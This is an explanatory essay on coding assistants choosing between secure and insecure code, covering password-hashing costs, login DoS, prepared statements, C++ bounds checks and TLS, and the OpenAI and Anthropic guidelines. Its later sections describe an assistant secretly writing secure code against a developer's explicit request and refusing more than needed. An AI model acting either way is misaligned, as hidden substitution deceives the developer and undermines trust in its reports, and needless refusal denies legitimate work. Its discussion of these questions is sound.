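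Suppose a control makes every request use 10% more processor time. A company that spends $1 million a year on servers would pay about $100,000 a year for it. If the control prevents only $30,000 in expected losses, the company should leave it out, even though its code is certain to be deployed. The running club, with a $60 server, would pay $6. To weigh this cost, the assistant needs an estimate of traffic, which it doesn't have. But busier sites usually have more members to protect, so the expected loss prevented (rL) and the running cost (c1) tend to grow together.

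### Slowness that hurts before deployment

In automated tests, c0 is well above zero. At the site's setting, hashing takes six minutes across 200 tests that each create a member and log in. A developer who waits for ten runs loses an hour, worth $120. Hashing prevented $1,000 in expected losses in the earlier example, so if the $120 is lost whether or not the site goes live, the threshold probability rises from 0.4% to about 12%. Using a lower work factor in the tests brings the threshold back down.

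In a benchmark, a security check that slows one of two sorting functions more than the other can reverse the result of the comparison. In research code, a check that adds 5% to the running time of a 500-hour simulation makes it take 25 hours longer. If the simulation runs on the researcher's own machine and reads only the researcher's own data, there may be no attacker for the check to stop.

On a small device, the secure version may not run at all. A microcontroller with half a megabyte of memory can't compute a hash that needs 19 MiB, even during development. Bcrypt needs only about 4 KB, so it can be a reasonable choice there. In these cases the assistant can usually tell from the request that speed or memory matters.

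### Logins per second and memory at peak

Suppose the club opens entries for a popular race and 300 members log in within a minute, an average of five a second. Each hash occupies one core for 0.914 seconds at the site's setting, so a core can check about 1.1 passwords a second. The table applies the same calculation to other settings that Gupta timed.

| Setting | Time per hash | Logins per second per core | Cores for 5 logins a second | Memory for 50 hashes at once |
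|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon2id, 19 MiB, 2 passes | 71 ms | 14 | 1 | 950 MiB |
| Argon2id, 46 MiB, 1 pass | 114 ms | 8.7 | 1 | 2,300 MiB |
| scrypt, 32 MiB | 214 ms | 4.7 | 2 | 1,600 MiB |
| bcrypt, work factor 12 | 394 ms | 2.5 | 2 | under 1 MiB |
| scrypt, 128 MiB | 914 ms | 1.1 | 5 | 6,400 MiB |

A developer who leaves out the `method` argument gets the settings in the 32 MiB row, according to Debian's copy of the Werkzeug source code. The times depend heavily on the machine. Stella Ops' figure for the first row was 175 milliseconds, more than twice Gupta's.

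Memory use depends on how many hashes are in progress at once. With five cores, five logins a second at 0.914 seconds each means 4.6 hashes in progress on average, or about 585 MiB. With two cores, logins arrive faster than they finish. Unless the web server limits how many requests it handles at once, the backlog grows by nearly three a second and passes 50 after about 18 seconds. Each unfinished hash holds 128 MiB, so a small server runs out of memory well before the backlog reaches 50.

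If 300 members log in once a week for a year, hashing their passwords takes four hours of processor time, which costs 20 cents at $0.05 per core-hour. But a server large enough for the peak needs four more cores all year. Those cost about $1,750, more than the $1,000 in expected losses that hashing prevents. That is a reason to change the hash setting rather than stop hashing. Argon2id at 19 MiB handles the same peak on one core, which justifies the extra package on a busy site. The club could also keep scrypt, limit how many hashes run at once, and let some members wait a minute on the day entries open.

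*Concepts for sizing CPU and memory resources*, a guide for the open-source login server Keycloak, recommends one virtual processor for every 15 password logins a second, plus 150% spare capacity for spikes. Keycloak tested this ratio up to 300 logins a second, and the guide attributes most of the processor time to hashing. Keycloak uses Argon2 with 7 MiB and five passes, which took 51 milliseconds in Gupta's test. If a login involved only the hash, that would allow almost 20 logins a second, which agrees fairly well with Keycloak's figure of 15.

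An untested setting can greatly increase processor time, as it did in an earlier version of Keycloak. Version 24 raised the number of PBKDF2 iterations from 27,500 to 210,000, and Keycloak (2024) reported that each hash then took more than ten times as much processor time. Red Hat's *Concepts for sizing CPU and memory resources*, which covers that generation of the software, recommends three virtual processors for eight logins a second. Version 25 switched to Argon2, which Keycloak says gives better security for almost the same processor time as PBKDF2 took before the increase.

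Slower password-hashing settings bring diminishing benefits. *Evaluating Argon2 Adoption and Effectiveness in Real-World Software* (Tippe and Berner, 2025) models an attacker who spends $1 on guessing each leaked password, with costs based on cryptocurrency mining. Compared with the fast hash SHA-256, Argon2 at 46 MiB lowered the share of strong passwords that the attacker guessed by 42.5%. Going from 46 MiB to 2 GiB lowered it by a further 23.3%, but used more than 60 times as much processor time on Gupta's laptop. The setting hardly mattered for weak passwords, because the attacker guessed at least 96.9% of them in every case. Tippe and Berner created the strong passwords artificially, by doubling the estimated strength of real leaked ones. Even so, the result supports a moderate setting for a site whose traffic is unknown.

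### An attacker who makes the site compute hashes

Anyone can make the site compute a hash by submitting a wrong password. Sending the request takes almost no effort, but hashing the password occupies a core for most of a second, so a couple of requests a second can keep a one-core server too busy to serve real members. The *Password Storage Cheat Sheet* warns that a work factor set too high allows this kind of attack.

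OliveTin, a tool that lets people run prepared commands from a web page, had a page that hashed any password sent to it, without requiring a login or limiting requests. In a test, 50 simultaneous requests used about 3.2 GB of memory and made the service unstable, according to GitHub's *GHSA-PC8G-78PF-4XRP* (2026). Attackers could also overload Mattermost, a chat server, by trying to log in with passwords several megabytes long, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24458* (2026). A limit of, say, 1,000 characters stops this without affecting real passphrases.

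The site can also limit how many hashes run at once. Keycloak's default limit is the number of cores, since starting more hashes than that uses more memory without finishing them sooner. In Flask this takes a few lines:

```python
from threading import BoundedSemaphore

hash_slots = BoundedSemaphore(2)

with hash_slots:
    correct = check_password_hash(row["password"], request.form["password"])
```

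A third login now waits until one of the first two finishes, and hashing at login never uses more than 256 MiB. The limit applies to one process, so a site that runs four processes can use four times as much. The sign-up page needs the same limit.

This protects the server's memory, but real members still have to queue behind the attacker's requests. The site therefore also needs to limit login attempts and check that limit before computing the hash. Hashing makes the limit more valuable, because the limit now protects the server as well as the members' passwords.

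If the site counts a failed login only after the hash is finished, an attacker can send many guesses at once and have them all checked before the first failure counts. Keycloak fixed this in version 25.0.3 by rejecting login attempts that arrive while another is in progress.

### What prepared statements cost

Placeholders add almost no running time to the club's search, because SQLite runs inside the program. If the site grows and moves to PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a separate server, the program may also use prepared statements, which the server parses once and keeps for reuse. Preparing a query and then running it takes two messages and two replies. If each exchange takes one millisecond, a page with ten different queries takes ten milliseconds longer the first time.

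PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* explains that preparing a statement helps most when one session runs many similar statements, especially if they are complicated to plan. For a query that runs once, the program can send the command and its values together without preparing a named statement. Psycopg, a Python library for PostgreSQL, does this by default and prepares a query only after the program has run it several times.

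Reused plans can cause larger delays. Before PostgreSQL runs a query, it chooses a plan, such as reading the whole table or looking up rows through an index. A custom plan is made for the actual value, while a generic plan has to work for any value. Suppose a table has 100,000 members, of whom 99% are "active", 100 are "banned" and the rest are "lapsed". According to an older PostgreSQL manual hosted by Crunchy Data, a generic plan for a column with three distinct values is based on each value matching 33% of rows. Reading the whole table is sensible when a third of the rows match, but wasteful when only the 100 banned members do.

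PostgreSQL uses custom plans for the first five runs, then compares their average estimated cost with that of a generic plan. If the first five searches are all for "active", each custom plan reads the whole table, so the generic plan looks about as good and PostgreSQL may start using it. A later search for "banned" is then slow, although the same query with the value pasted into the text would be fast.

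The developer can keep the placeholder and change how PostgreSQL plans the query. `EXPLAIN EXECUTE` shows which kind of plan is in use, because a generic plan contains `$1` where a custom plan contains the value. If the generic plan is the problem, this setting avoids it:

```sql
SET plan_cache_mode = force_custom_plan;
```

PostgreSQL then plans the query afresh each time, which takes a little longer but allows the index for "banned".

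Prepared statements can cause errors rather than delays when a site uses a connection pooler. Opening a database connection is slow, so a busy site may use a pooler such as PgBouncer to share a few open connections among many requests. In transaction pooling, each transaction may use a different database session. A prepared statement exists only in the session that created it, so it may be missing when a later request needs it. A developer testing on a laptop without a pooler won't see this error.

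Psycopg's *Prepared statements* advises disabling prepared statements, by setting `prepare_threshold` to `None`, unless the connection pooler explicitly supports them. Queries stay parameterized because Psycopg still sends the values separately from the SQL. An assistant that reads "disable prepared statements" in an error report should change that setting and keep the placeholders.

Since version 1.21.0, PgBouncer has been able to recreate a prepared statement on whichever session it uses. Psycopg supports this starting with Psycopg 3.2 and PgBouncer 1.22. According to newer PgBouncer documentation, reproduced by Pigsty, the feature is now on by default for up to 200 statements. It works for statements that a library prepares through PostgreSQL's protocol, but not for a `PREPARE` command that the developer writes in SQL.

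### Bounds checks in C++

A C++ program that reads the eleventh item of a ten-item list may read whatever is next to the list in memory. Attackers use such mistakes to steal data or take over programs. Python and Java check every position before they use it, but C++ traditionally does not, because the check takes time.

Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company added these checks to its existing software by switching on a hardened version of libc++, a C++ standard library. In this version, lists and similar structures check each access and stop the program if the position is out of range. The compiler removes checks that it can prove unnecessary. The remaining checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30%, down from 0.35% before engineers found and removed one that wasn't needed.

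Google first used the hardened library in tests and pre-production environments, then introduced it to live services gradually over several months, because a mistake that had done no visible harm could now stop a service. A few speed-critical pieces of code still skip the checks, and Google reviews each one for safety. The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and crashes caused by invalid memory access fell by 30%.

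Even 0.30% is a lot of computing for a company with around 100,000 production services, the rough figure in a presentation by Google (2025). Google judged the protection worth that cost, and its first post recommends the hardened mode to everyone who uses C++. A developer with a recent version of libc++ can turn it on with one compiler option:

```
-D_LIBCPP_HARDENING_MODE=_LIBCPP_HARDENING_MODE_FAST
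```

The average may be far too low for a program that spends nearly all its time reading lists in a tight loop, as many simulations do. But the checks can save time during development, because they turn an obscure memory error into an immediate crash at the faulty line. They also catch errors that would otherwise make a simulation produce wrong numbers. A researcher can keep them on for short trial runs, measure how much they slow the program, and decide whether to turn them off for the 500-hour run. They don't cover memory that a program reaches through ordinary pointers, so they wouldn't stop the `malloc` mistake described earlier.

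### Encrypted connections

TLS encrypts data sent between a browser and a site, so nobody on the same network can read a member's password. Most of the extra computing happens when a connection opens, because the two sides have to agree on keys and the site has to prove its identity.

Keycloak's sizing guide gives a rough upper limit for the processor time that encrypted connections take. In one test, programs logged in with their own credentials, so Keycloak hashed no user passwords. Each program opened a new encrypted connection for a single request, and Keycloak did the encryption itself. One virtual processor handled 120 such requests a second, or about 8 milliseconds each, mostly spent opening connections. On Intel and AMD processors the figure was as low as half that. According to the same guide, a password login takes about 67 milliseconds of processor time.

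TLS alone takes somewhat less than 8 milliseconds, but Keycloak didn't run the same test without encryption, so the exact figure is unknown. Even at the full figure, a million new connections would use 2.3 hours of processor time, or 12 cents at the earlier price. A browser normally keeps its connection open for several requests, so the time per request is lower still.

For the club, c1 is therefore negligible and TLS is clearly worthwhile. The site doesn't need TLS while the browser and the program are on the same laptop, and many hosting platforms set it up automatically. The extra running time matters more for a service that receives millions of short requests from other programs. Its developer should reuse connections before considering dropping encryption.

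### What to do without a measurement

An assistant usually can't measure how the code will perform on a server that doesn't exist yet. It should write the secure version, tell the developer roughly what it costs, and leave a setting for adjusting it. On the members' site, the setting can be an environment variable:

```python
# One hash needs 128 MiB of memory and may take about a second.
# If memory runs short, try scrypt:65536:8:2, which needs half as much.
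HASH_METHOD = os.environ.get("HASH_METHOD", "scrypt:131072:8:1")

stored = generate_password_hash(request.form["password"], method=HASH_METHOD)
```

OWASP considers the two settings equally strong. Unlike the signing key, this variable can safely have a fallback value, because a developer who never sets it gets the stronger protection and an attacker gains nothing from knowing it. The tests can use a much faster setting in their own configuration, which the live site never loads. Changing the variable doesn't lock anyone out, but existing members' hashes keep the old setting until the site replaces them, for instance when each member next logs in.

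When developers measure, they should use the live server or an identical one. Ory, which makes a login server called Kratos, provides a tool that finds suitable Argon2 settings, and tells users to run it under exactly the same conditions as the server. A setting chosen on a laptop with 16 GB of memory could crash a small rented machine.

argon2-cffi's *Choosing Parameters* says its defaults, at about 50 milliseconds per hash, are probably fine for most people. For finer tuning, it recommends choosing how much memory and time each hash may use, starting with one pass, and adding passes until the hash takes that long. If one pass is already too slow, the developer should lower the memory.

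## When the developer has chosen the less secure version

The developer of the members' site never said how to store passwords, so the assistant had to guess, and hashing was a good guess. Suppose the developer now writes, "Store the passwords as plain text." This is an explicit choice of a less secure version. The assistant no longer has to guess what the developer wants on this point, but it does have to consider whether the decision is the developer's to make.

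Most decisions about the site, such as its name, layout and database, are clearly the developer's to make. Password storage is harder because the members bear much of the loss from a leak. A developer can accept a risk to their own project, but it is less clear that they can accept one for members who don't know about it.

### What the developer may mean

Some developers have made an informed decision. One might write, "Keep 'dev' as the signing key. This only runs on my laptop with three invented members, and I'm deleting it on Friday." A developer may also know about costs that the assistant can't see. A teacher giving the site to 30 students might want the key in the code so that the site starts on every laptop. If keeping the key out of the code means five minutes of setup for each student, at the same $120 an hour, it costs $300 instead of $10. With the earlier figures for the signing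 key, the threshold probability rises from 2% to 61%, so the teacher is probably right.

Others ask for a shortcut without knowing the risk, so they haven't decided to accept it. A developer who writes "Just save the passwords as text, the hashing keeps breaking my login" mainly wants a working login, guesses that plain text will provide one, and may never have thought about leaked passwords. The assistant should find out why the login fails. The cause may only be that sign-up hashes the password and login doesn't.

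Sometimes the insecure version comes from existing code. Suppose the developer asks for a new search page "in the same style as the others", and the ten existing queries all paste visitors' text into the database command. The developer probably means the names and the layout, so the request is hardly an explicit choice of insecure queries. Perhaps nobody ever made that choice, since an earlier assistant may have written the first query and later assistants copied it. A parameterized query works alongside the old ones, so the assistant can use one and mention the problem in the other ten.

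Other tasks need the flaw. A class on SQL injection needs a page that students can attack. A developer who wants to reproduce the O'Brien bug needs the query that fails. If the assistant uses a placeholder, the error disappears and the developer has nothing to test a fix against. A program that checks logins against an old table of MD5 hashes has to compute MD5, because existing members couldn't log in if it used any other function. The club can replace those hashes gradually, but the program has to read them until then.

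The assistant can usually learn more from the developer's reason than from the instruction itself. If the developer gives no reason, the assistant can say in one sentence what could go wrong. A developer who reads that sentence and keeps the instruction has made an informed decision, and the assistant didn't have to wait for an answer.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, faithfulness is the foundation and requires a model to understand what people intend and value rather than simply follow their words.

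OpenAI uses "developer" for someone who builds a product on its models and "user" for the person who talks to the model. The running club's developer is normally a user in this sense. The club's members are neither, because they never talk to the model.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages that matter most for an explicit choice, in which OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases people didn't foresee, such as when a developer asks for plain text because the login is broken. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" and risks "paternalism or worse".

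OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise consequences that the person may have overlooked and help them think. For example, the model can tell someone that they might later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision the person has already made. Similarly, an assistant may correctly predict that the club's developer would choose hashing after reading about leaked passwords. That prediction is a good reason to mention leaks, but it doesn't allow the assistant to hash the passwords as if the developer had agreed.

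Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad idea but letting them go ahead. He also reports that the model should check with someone who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should offer safer alternatives where needed. However, he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The email example is also of little help when a choice would mainly harm other people, because it is about what the sender would regret. OpenAI's value of minimizing harm is more relevant to those choices.

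The Model Spec also says a model should treat "the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This rule might seem to settle deployment uncertainty by requiring an assistant to treat all code as if it were going live.

But the rule concerns what the model itself does, such as deleting a file or sending an email while it works. Writing a line that stores passwords in plain text doesn't expose anyone, and whether the line ever does depends on how the developer uses it. OpenAI likewise discusses side effects when describing agents that fill in missing details on their own while acting in the world.

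The distinction matters less when the agent also deploys the code. If the developer asks for plain-text passwords on Tuesday and tells the same agent to publish the site on Saturday, publishing is the agent's own action, and exposing the passwords is a side effect. The agent should therefore mention the passwords again before publishing. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the update gives clearer guidance on when a model has authorization for side effects. OpenAI also made controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, and Mowshowitz notes that a user can explicitly override it.

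In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI has since replaced that version, but the advice suits this case well because storing plain text is harmless only on the assumption that no real person will sign up.

### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a document for Claude equivalent to OpenAI's Model Spec. It uses the document in training and says that it directly shapes Claude's behavior, although Claude may not always follow it. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its current models may not always follow the Model Spec.

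Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties, who don't give Claude instructions but whose interests it should consider. The club's developer is in the first group, and the club's members are third parties.

In a similar example from Anthropic, a user asks for a bug fix that Claude disagrees with. Claude "can voice its concerns but should nonetheless respect the wishes of the user". Anthropic bases this on people's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". It also wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them, which is a sensible way to treat the ten old queries.

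A stricter standard applies when the developer's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Claude should weigh a possible harm by how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Plain-text passwords raise little concern on any of these counts when the accounts are invented and stored on a laptop, but on a live site the harm affects every member, nobody can take back a leaked password, and no member agreed to the risk.

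Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what someone tells it to do. So it is worse for Claude to store passwords in plain text without being asked than to do it on request. This supports secure defaults when the developer says nothing, and it explains why an explicit choice matters even though the code is the same.

Claude usually can't check a claim such as "this is only a demo". Anthropic holds that someone who gives false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result. This is fair to the assistant, but it doesn't protect a member whose password leaks. Anthropic therefore also suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, which is similar to treating an assistant's habit as a policy, as described earlier.

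Companies that build products on Claude can change many of its defaults for their own users. A company that runs security courses could state in its standing instructions that every practice site should contain a flaw, so students wouldn't have to justify each request.

### The developer's authority and the members' interests

One reason to defer to the developer is that they know where the site will run, which other programs use its database and what the club plans to do next, while the assistant sees only a folder and a few sentences. The example of the teacher with 30 students shows how a fact outside the conversation can reverse the comparison between the secure and less secure versions.

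Deference also limits the influence of the few companies that train these models. An assistant that overrides one developer will tend to override thousands in the same way, including those with good reasons it hasn't seen before. A developer who gets a refusal can also switch to another assistant, which may write the plain-text version without any warning.

The first reason to protect the members is that they can't see the code, object to it or choose a different developer. When the developer says "I accept the risk", that covers at most the developer's own losses.

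The developer may also lack the knowledge or authority to accept the risk for the people it affects. Someone who has never programmed may know the club well but not know what a thief can do with its members' database. A software engineer may understand the risk very well but have no authority to accept it for their company, let alone for its customers.

Anthropic's comparison with a contractor gives limited support for protecting users against the developer's choice. Contractors follow a public building code that they didn't write and that inspectors enforce. A small club site usually has no inspector, so the assistant would be deciding what the rules are as well as refusing to break them. That is a reason to refuse only when the danger is clear and nearly every programmer accepts the rule, such as the rule against storing customers' passwords in plain text. There is no such agreement on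 whether a club needs multi-factor login.

Knowing whose data the site holds resolves much of the disagreement. While all the accounts are invented, there are no users to protect, and the choice concerns the developer's own project. Once real people sign up, knowing more about the project no longer gives the developer the right to decide for those users. The assistant can therefore often respect the choice by helping to keep real people's data out of the prototype.

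### Five ways to respond to three requests

An assistant can comply silently, comply with a one-line warning, comply while limiting who can reach the code or what data it holds, offer the secure version, or decline. The table compares these responses for three requests: hardcoding the signing key for a demo, storing passwords in plain text "for now", and storing them in plain text in an application that has customers.

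| Response | Hardcoded demo key | Plain text "for now" | Plain text with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Fine if the developer has explained why | The developer may not know the risk | Exposes the customers |
| Add a one-line warning | Usually enough | Helps, but is easy to forget | Still exposes the customers |
| Limit exposure | Useful if the demo goes online | Usually the best choice | Rarely possible, since real data is already there |
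| Offer the secure version | Helpful if it takes a minute | Worth doing as well | Necessary |
| Decline | Unreasonable | Excessive | Justified for this part of the task |

For the demo key, both positions lead to the same answer. The key protects nothing of value on a laptop, and if the site later goes live, the developer can replace it, though members will have to log in again. The assistant should write `"dev"`. Unless the developer has already explained the risk, it should also say that on a public site, anyone who knows the key could log in as any member.

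With a "demo key" for a paid service, the assistant should warn about the bill instead. The developer would bear most of that loss, so it is still their choice.

People who favor deference and people who favor protection disagree more about storing passwords in plain text "for now." Those who favor deference would point out that the site has no members yet and the developer can add hashing in two minutes. Those who favor protection would answer that a friend's real password could leak before the developer adds it.

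A one-line warning is worth adding even if it rarely changes a developer's mind. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read, which costs 33 cents of the developer's time, and persuades one developer in ten to spend two minutes, or $4, on hashing. The average cost per warning is then 73 cents. If 2% of these sites would otherwise go live unchanged, and hashing prevents $1,000 in expected losses on each, the warning prevents an average of $2 in losses. Repeating it after every edit would cost another 33 cents each time and probably persuade hardly anyone.

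Limiting who can connect to the site protects it better than a warning does, because the limit still works if the developer forgets the warning. The simplest way is to start the site with `flask run`, which by default accepts connections only from the same computer. But this protects the site only while it runs on the developer's computer, because a hosting platform usually starts the program with its own server software and settings.

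Invented accounts are a better limit because they stay in place when the code moves. The assistant can suggest leaving out the sign-up page for the moment and filling the table from a short list:

```python
# Demo accounts with plain-text passwords. Hash passwords before adding sign-up.
DEMO_MEMBERS = [("Ann", "demo-ann"), ("Tom", "demo-tom")]
```

If the version with demo accounts goes online by mistake, its database holds no real person's password. But it changes what the developer gets, so if they asked for a working sign-up page, the assistant should build that page and offer the demo accounts as an alternative.

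The assistant can also consider why the developer might want plain-text passwords. Developers often want to log in as different members while testing, and a list of accounts with known passwords lets them do this even if the database stores hashes. Offering something that meets the developer's need is more likely to persuade them than a reminder about good practice.

The third request might read, "We have 3,000 customers. Store their passwords as text so the support team can look them up." The assistant knows this code will be deployed, and the customers have not agreed to the risk. It should decline to write that part, say so plainly, and offer hashing with a reset link that the support team can send. It can still do the rest of the task. Neither company's document explicitly requires this answer, but it follows fairly directly from Anthropic's standard for harm to third parties. An open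 refusal is also compatible with OpenAI's warning about substituted judgment, because the developer knows what the assistant has left out and can still write it without the assistant's help.

If the assistant refuses but offers a working alternative, a developer who depends on it for every line will probably use the alternative, because they can't easily write the insecure version themselves. The refusal does little to stop a professional, since storing a password as plain text is the easiest way for a program to handle it.

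The assistant shouldn't refuse every request that involves real customers' plain-text passwords. If an old application already stores passwords in plain text, a script to hash them has to read them first, and refusing to write it would leave the customers exposed.

### Why the assistant shouldn't secretly use the secure version

Suppose the developer asks the assistant to store passwords in plain text, and the assistant hashes them anyway without mentioning it. The members are safer, and the developer doesn't notice because sign-up and login still work.

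Secretly substituting hashing for the plain text a developer asked for can save more money than openly offering it, so the objection to secrecy can't rest on these costs alone. If 1,000 developers ask for plain text "for now" and 20 of them would go live without changing it, hashing for everyone prevents $20,000 in expected losses. It costs at most $4,000 in reading time, plus $6,000 if 50 developers lose an hour each because they really needed plain text, for a net saving of $10,000. An open offer that half the developers accept prevents $10,000 in losses and costs about $2,300, including the time to read the offer, for a net saving of about $7,700.

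The main objection to substituting more secure code without saying so is that it deceives the developer. Someone who asks for plain text and receives code that seems to work will believe that the database holds plain text. Anthropic wants Claude never to create false impressions, "whether through actions, technically true statements" or other means, and the silent substitution creates one. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to help with a watered-down version of a task without telling the person why. OpenAI's objection to a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants applies even more directly here.

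The false belief can also cause damage that the assistant didn't foresee. Perhaps the club has a check-in program for races that compares a typed password with the one in the database, which is why the developer asked for plain text. On race day, the program rejects everybody. The developer looks for the mistake in the check-in program because they think the passwords are stored as text. In the bug reproduction, a placeholder that the assistant added secretly would make the developer think the bug had gone away by itself. Students in the security class might conclude the attack doesn't work.

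The assistant may also be wrong about the members, the risk or the purpose of the code, and the developer can't correct it if the change is secret. A developer who is told "I've hashed these although you asked for plain text" can object immediately. That is still a poor response to an explicit choice, but it is honest, and the developer only has to send one more message rather than work through a day of confusion.

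Finally, developers who discover one secret change can no longer trust that the assistant followed their other instructions. They would have to read all the code to check, and many people use an assistant because they can't or don't want to do that. Developers who never read the code rely almost entirely on the assistant's account of its work to know what the site does, and saving a minute on password storage isn't worth making that account unreliable.

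### How to disclose a default

A secure default that nobody disputed can also surprise the developer, so the assistant should mention it if the developer is likely to notice the difference. Infobae describes an example from the Model Spec in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable working hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

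For the members' site, the assistant could write: "I hashed the passwords, so you won't be able to read them in the database. To log in as a test member, use the accounts in `demo.py`." The developer then knows what is different and how to keep testing, and can ask for something else, much as customers could with CISA's proposed loosening guides.

The parameterized search query doesn't need a message like this. It finds the same members as the quick version and is the ordinary way to write a query, so a message about it would only make the important ones harder to find. Anthropic lists excessive warnings and lectures among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. But if the developer had asked for a query built by joining strings, the assistant should say that it used a placeholder instead.

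A good warning describes the consequence, such as "Anyone who gets `members.db` can read every password, including ones people also use for email." Someone who has never programmed can understand that. "This isn't secure for production" is slightly shorter, but the developer has to know what production means and whether the site is in it.

The assistant should put the note both in its message and next to the line in the code. The developer is more likely to read the message, but the next person or agent to edit the site may see only the code. A comment is weak protection, though. In their audit, Deng and colleagues found live applications containing reminders that nobody had acted on. An agent that later works on the deployment should therefore raise the issue again rather than assume somebody has dealt with it.

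### What models did when prompts asked for shortcuts

Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested how much a request for an insecure shortcut changes the code. They wrote 150 programming tasks involving cryptography, such as encrypting a message, storing a password or checking a website's certificate, and made three prompts for each. The insecure prompt gave plausible but bad guidance, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility or hardcoding a key for simplicity. The neutral prompt asked for production-ready code and gave no security guidance. The secure prompt listed good practices to follow and specific mistakes to avoid.

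Seven models answered every prompt five times, producing 15,750 Python programs. Another model, GPT-4o, then searched each program for 58 types of flaw. The table shows the share of programs with at least one flaw under the neutral prompt, and how many percentage points that share rose or fell under each of the other two prompts.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Change with insecure prompt | Change with secure prompt |
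|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | +8.3 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | −8.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | −7.8 | −7.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 71.3% | +13.2 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% | +9.2 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 76.1% | +5.6 | −2.8 |
| All seven | 74.2% | +2.7 | −2.5 |

Asking for a shortcut raised the overall rate of flawed programs by only 2.7 percentage points, and asking for security lowered it by 2.5. Three of the seven models produced fewer flawed programs with the insecure prompt than with the neutral one, and for GPT-5.1 Codex the difference was more than eight points. Most flawed programs in this test therefore didn't depend on a request for insecure code.

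The differences could be small even if the models followed their instructions, because a program counts as flawed whether it contains one problem or five. A model could follow the bad advice and add a second flaw to an already flawed program without changing the rate. Manolov and colleagues found that secure prompts often prevented the particular mistake they named, but other weaknesses remained. They tentatively suggest that models respond to the stated requirement without checking whether the whole design is secure. So when a developer agrees to replace a hardcoded key, the encryption around it may still be insecure.

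The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. GPT-4o counted some fairly strict items, such as a signature method that is hard to change later. Manolov and colleagues checked 210 programs by hand. They describe this sample as 9.33% of the programs, but it is 9.33% of one model's output and only 1.3% of the total. They found GPT-4o's judgments 86% accurate. Errors at that rate could hide or exaggerate a difference of two or three points if GPT-4o made more of them with one kind of prompt. All seven models are at least a year old, and three are small.

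The insecure prompts most resemble requests from a developer who wants a shortcut without knowing the risk, so the results provide little evidence about informed decisions or tasks that need the flaw. GPT-4o also received only the code, with instructions to disregard comments as evidence. The rates therefore can't show how often a model warned the developer, declined part of the request or secretly wrote the secure version. To measure that, researchers would have to keep each model's whole reply and compare what it told the developer with what the code does.
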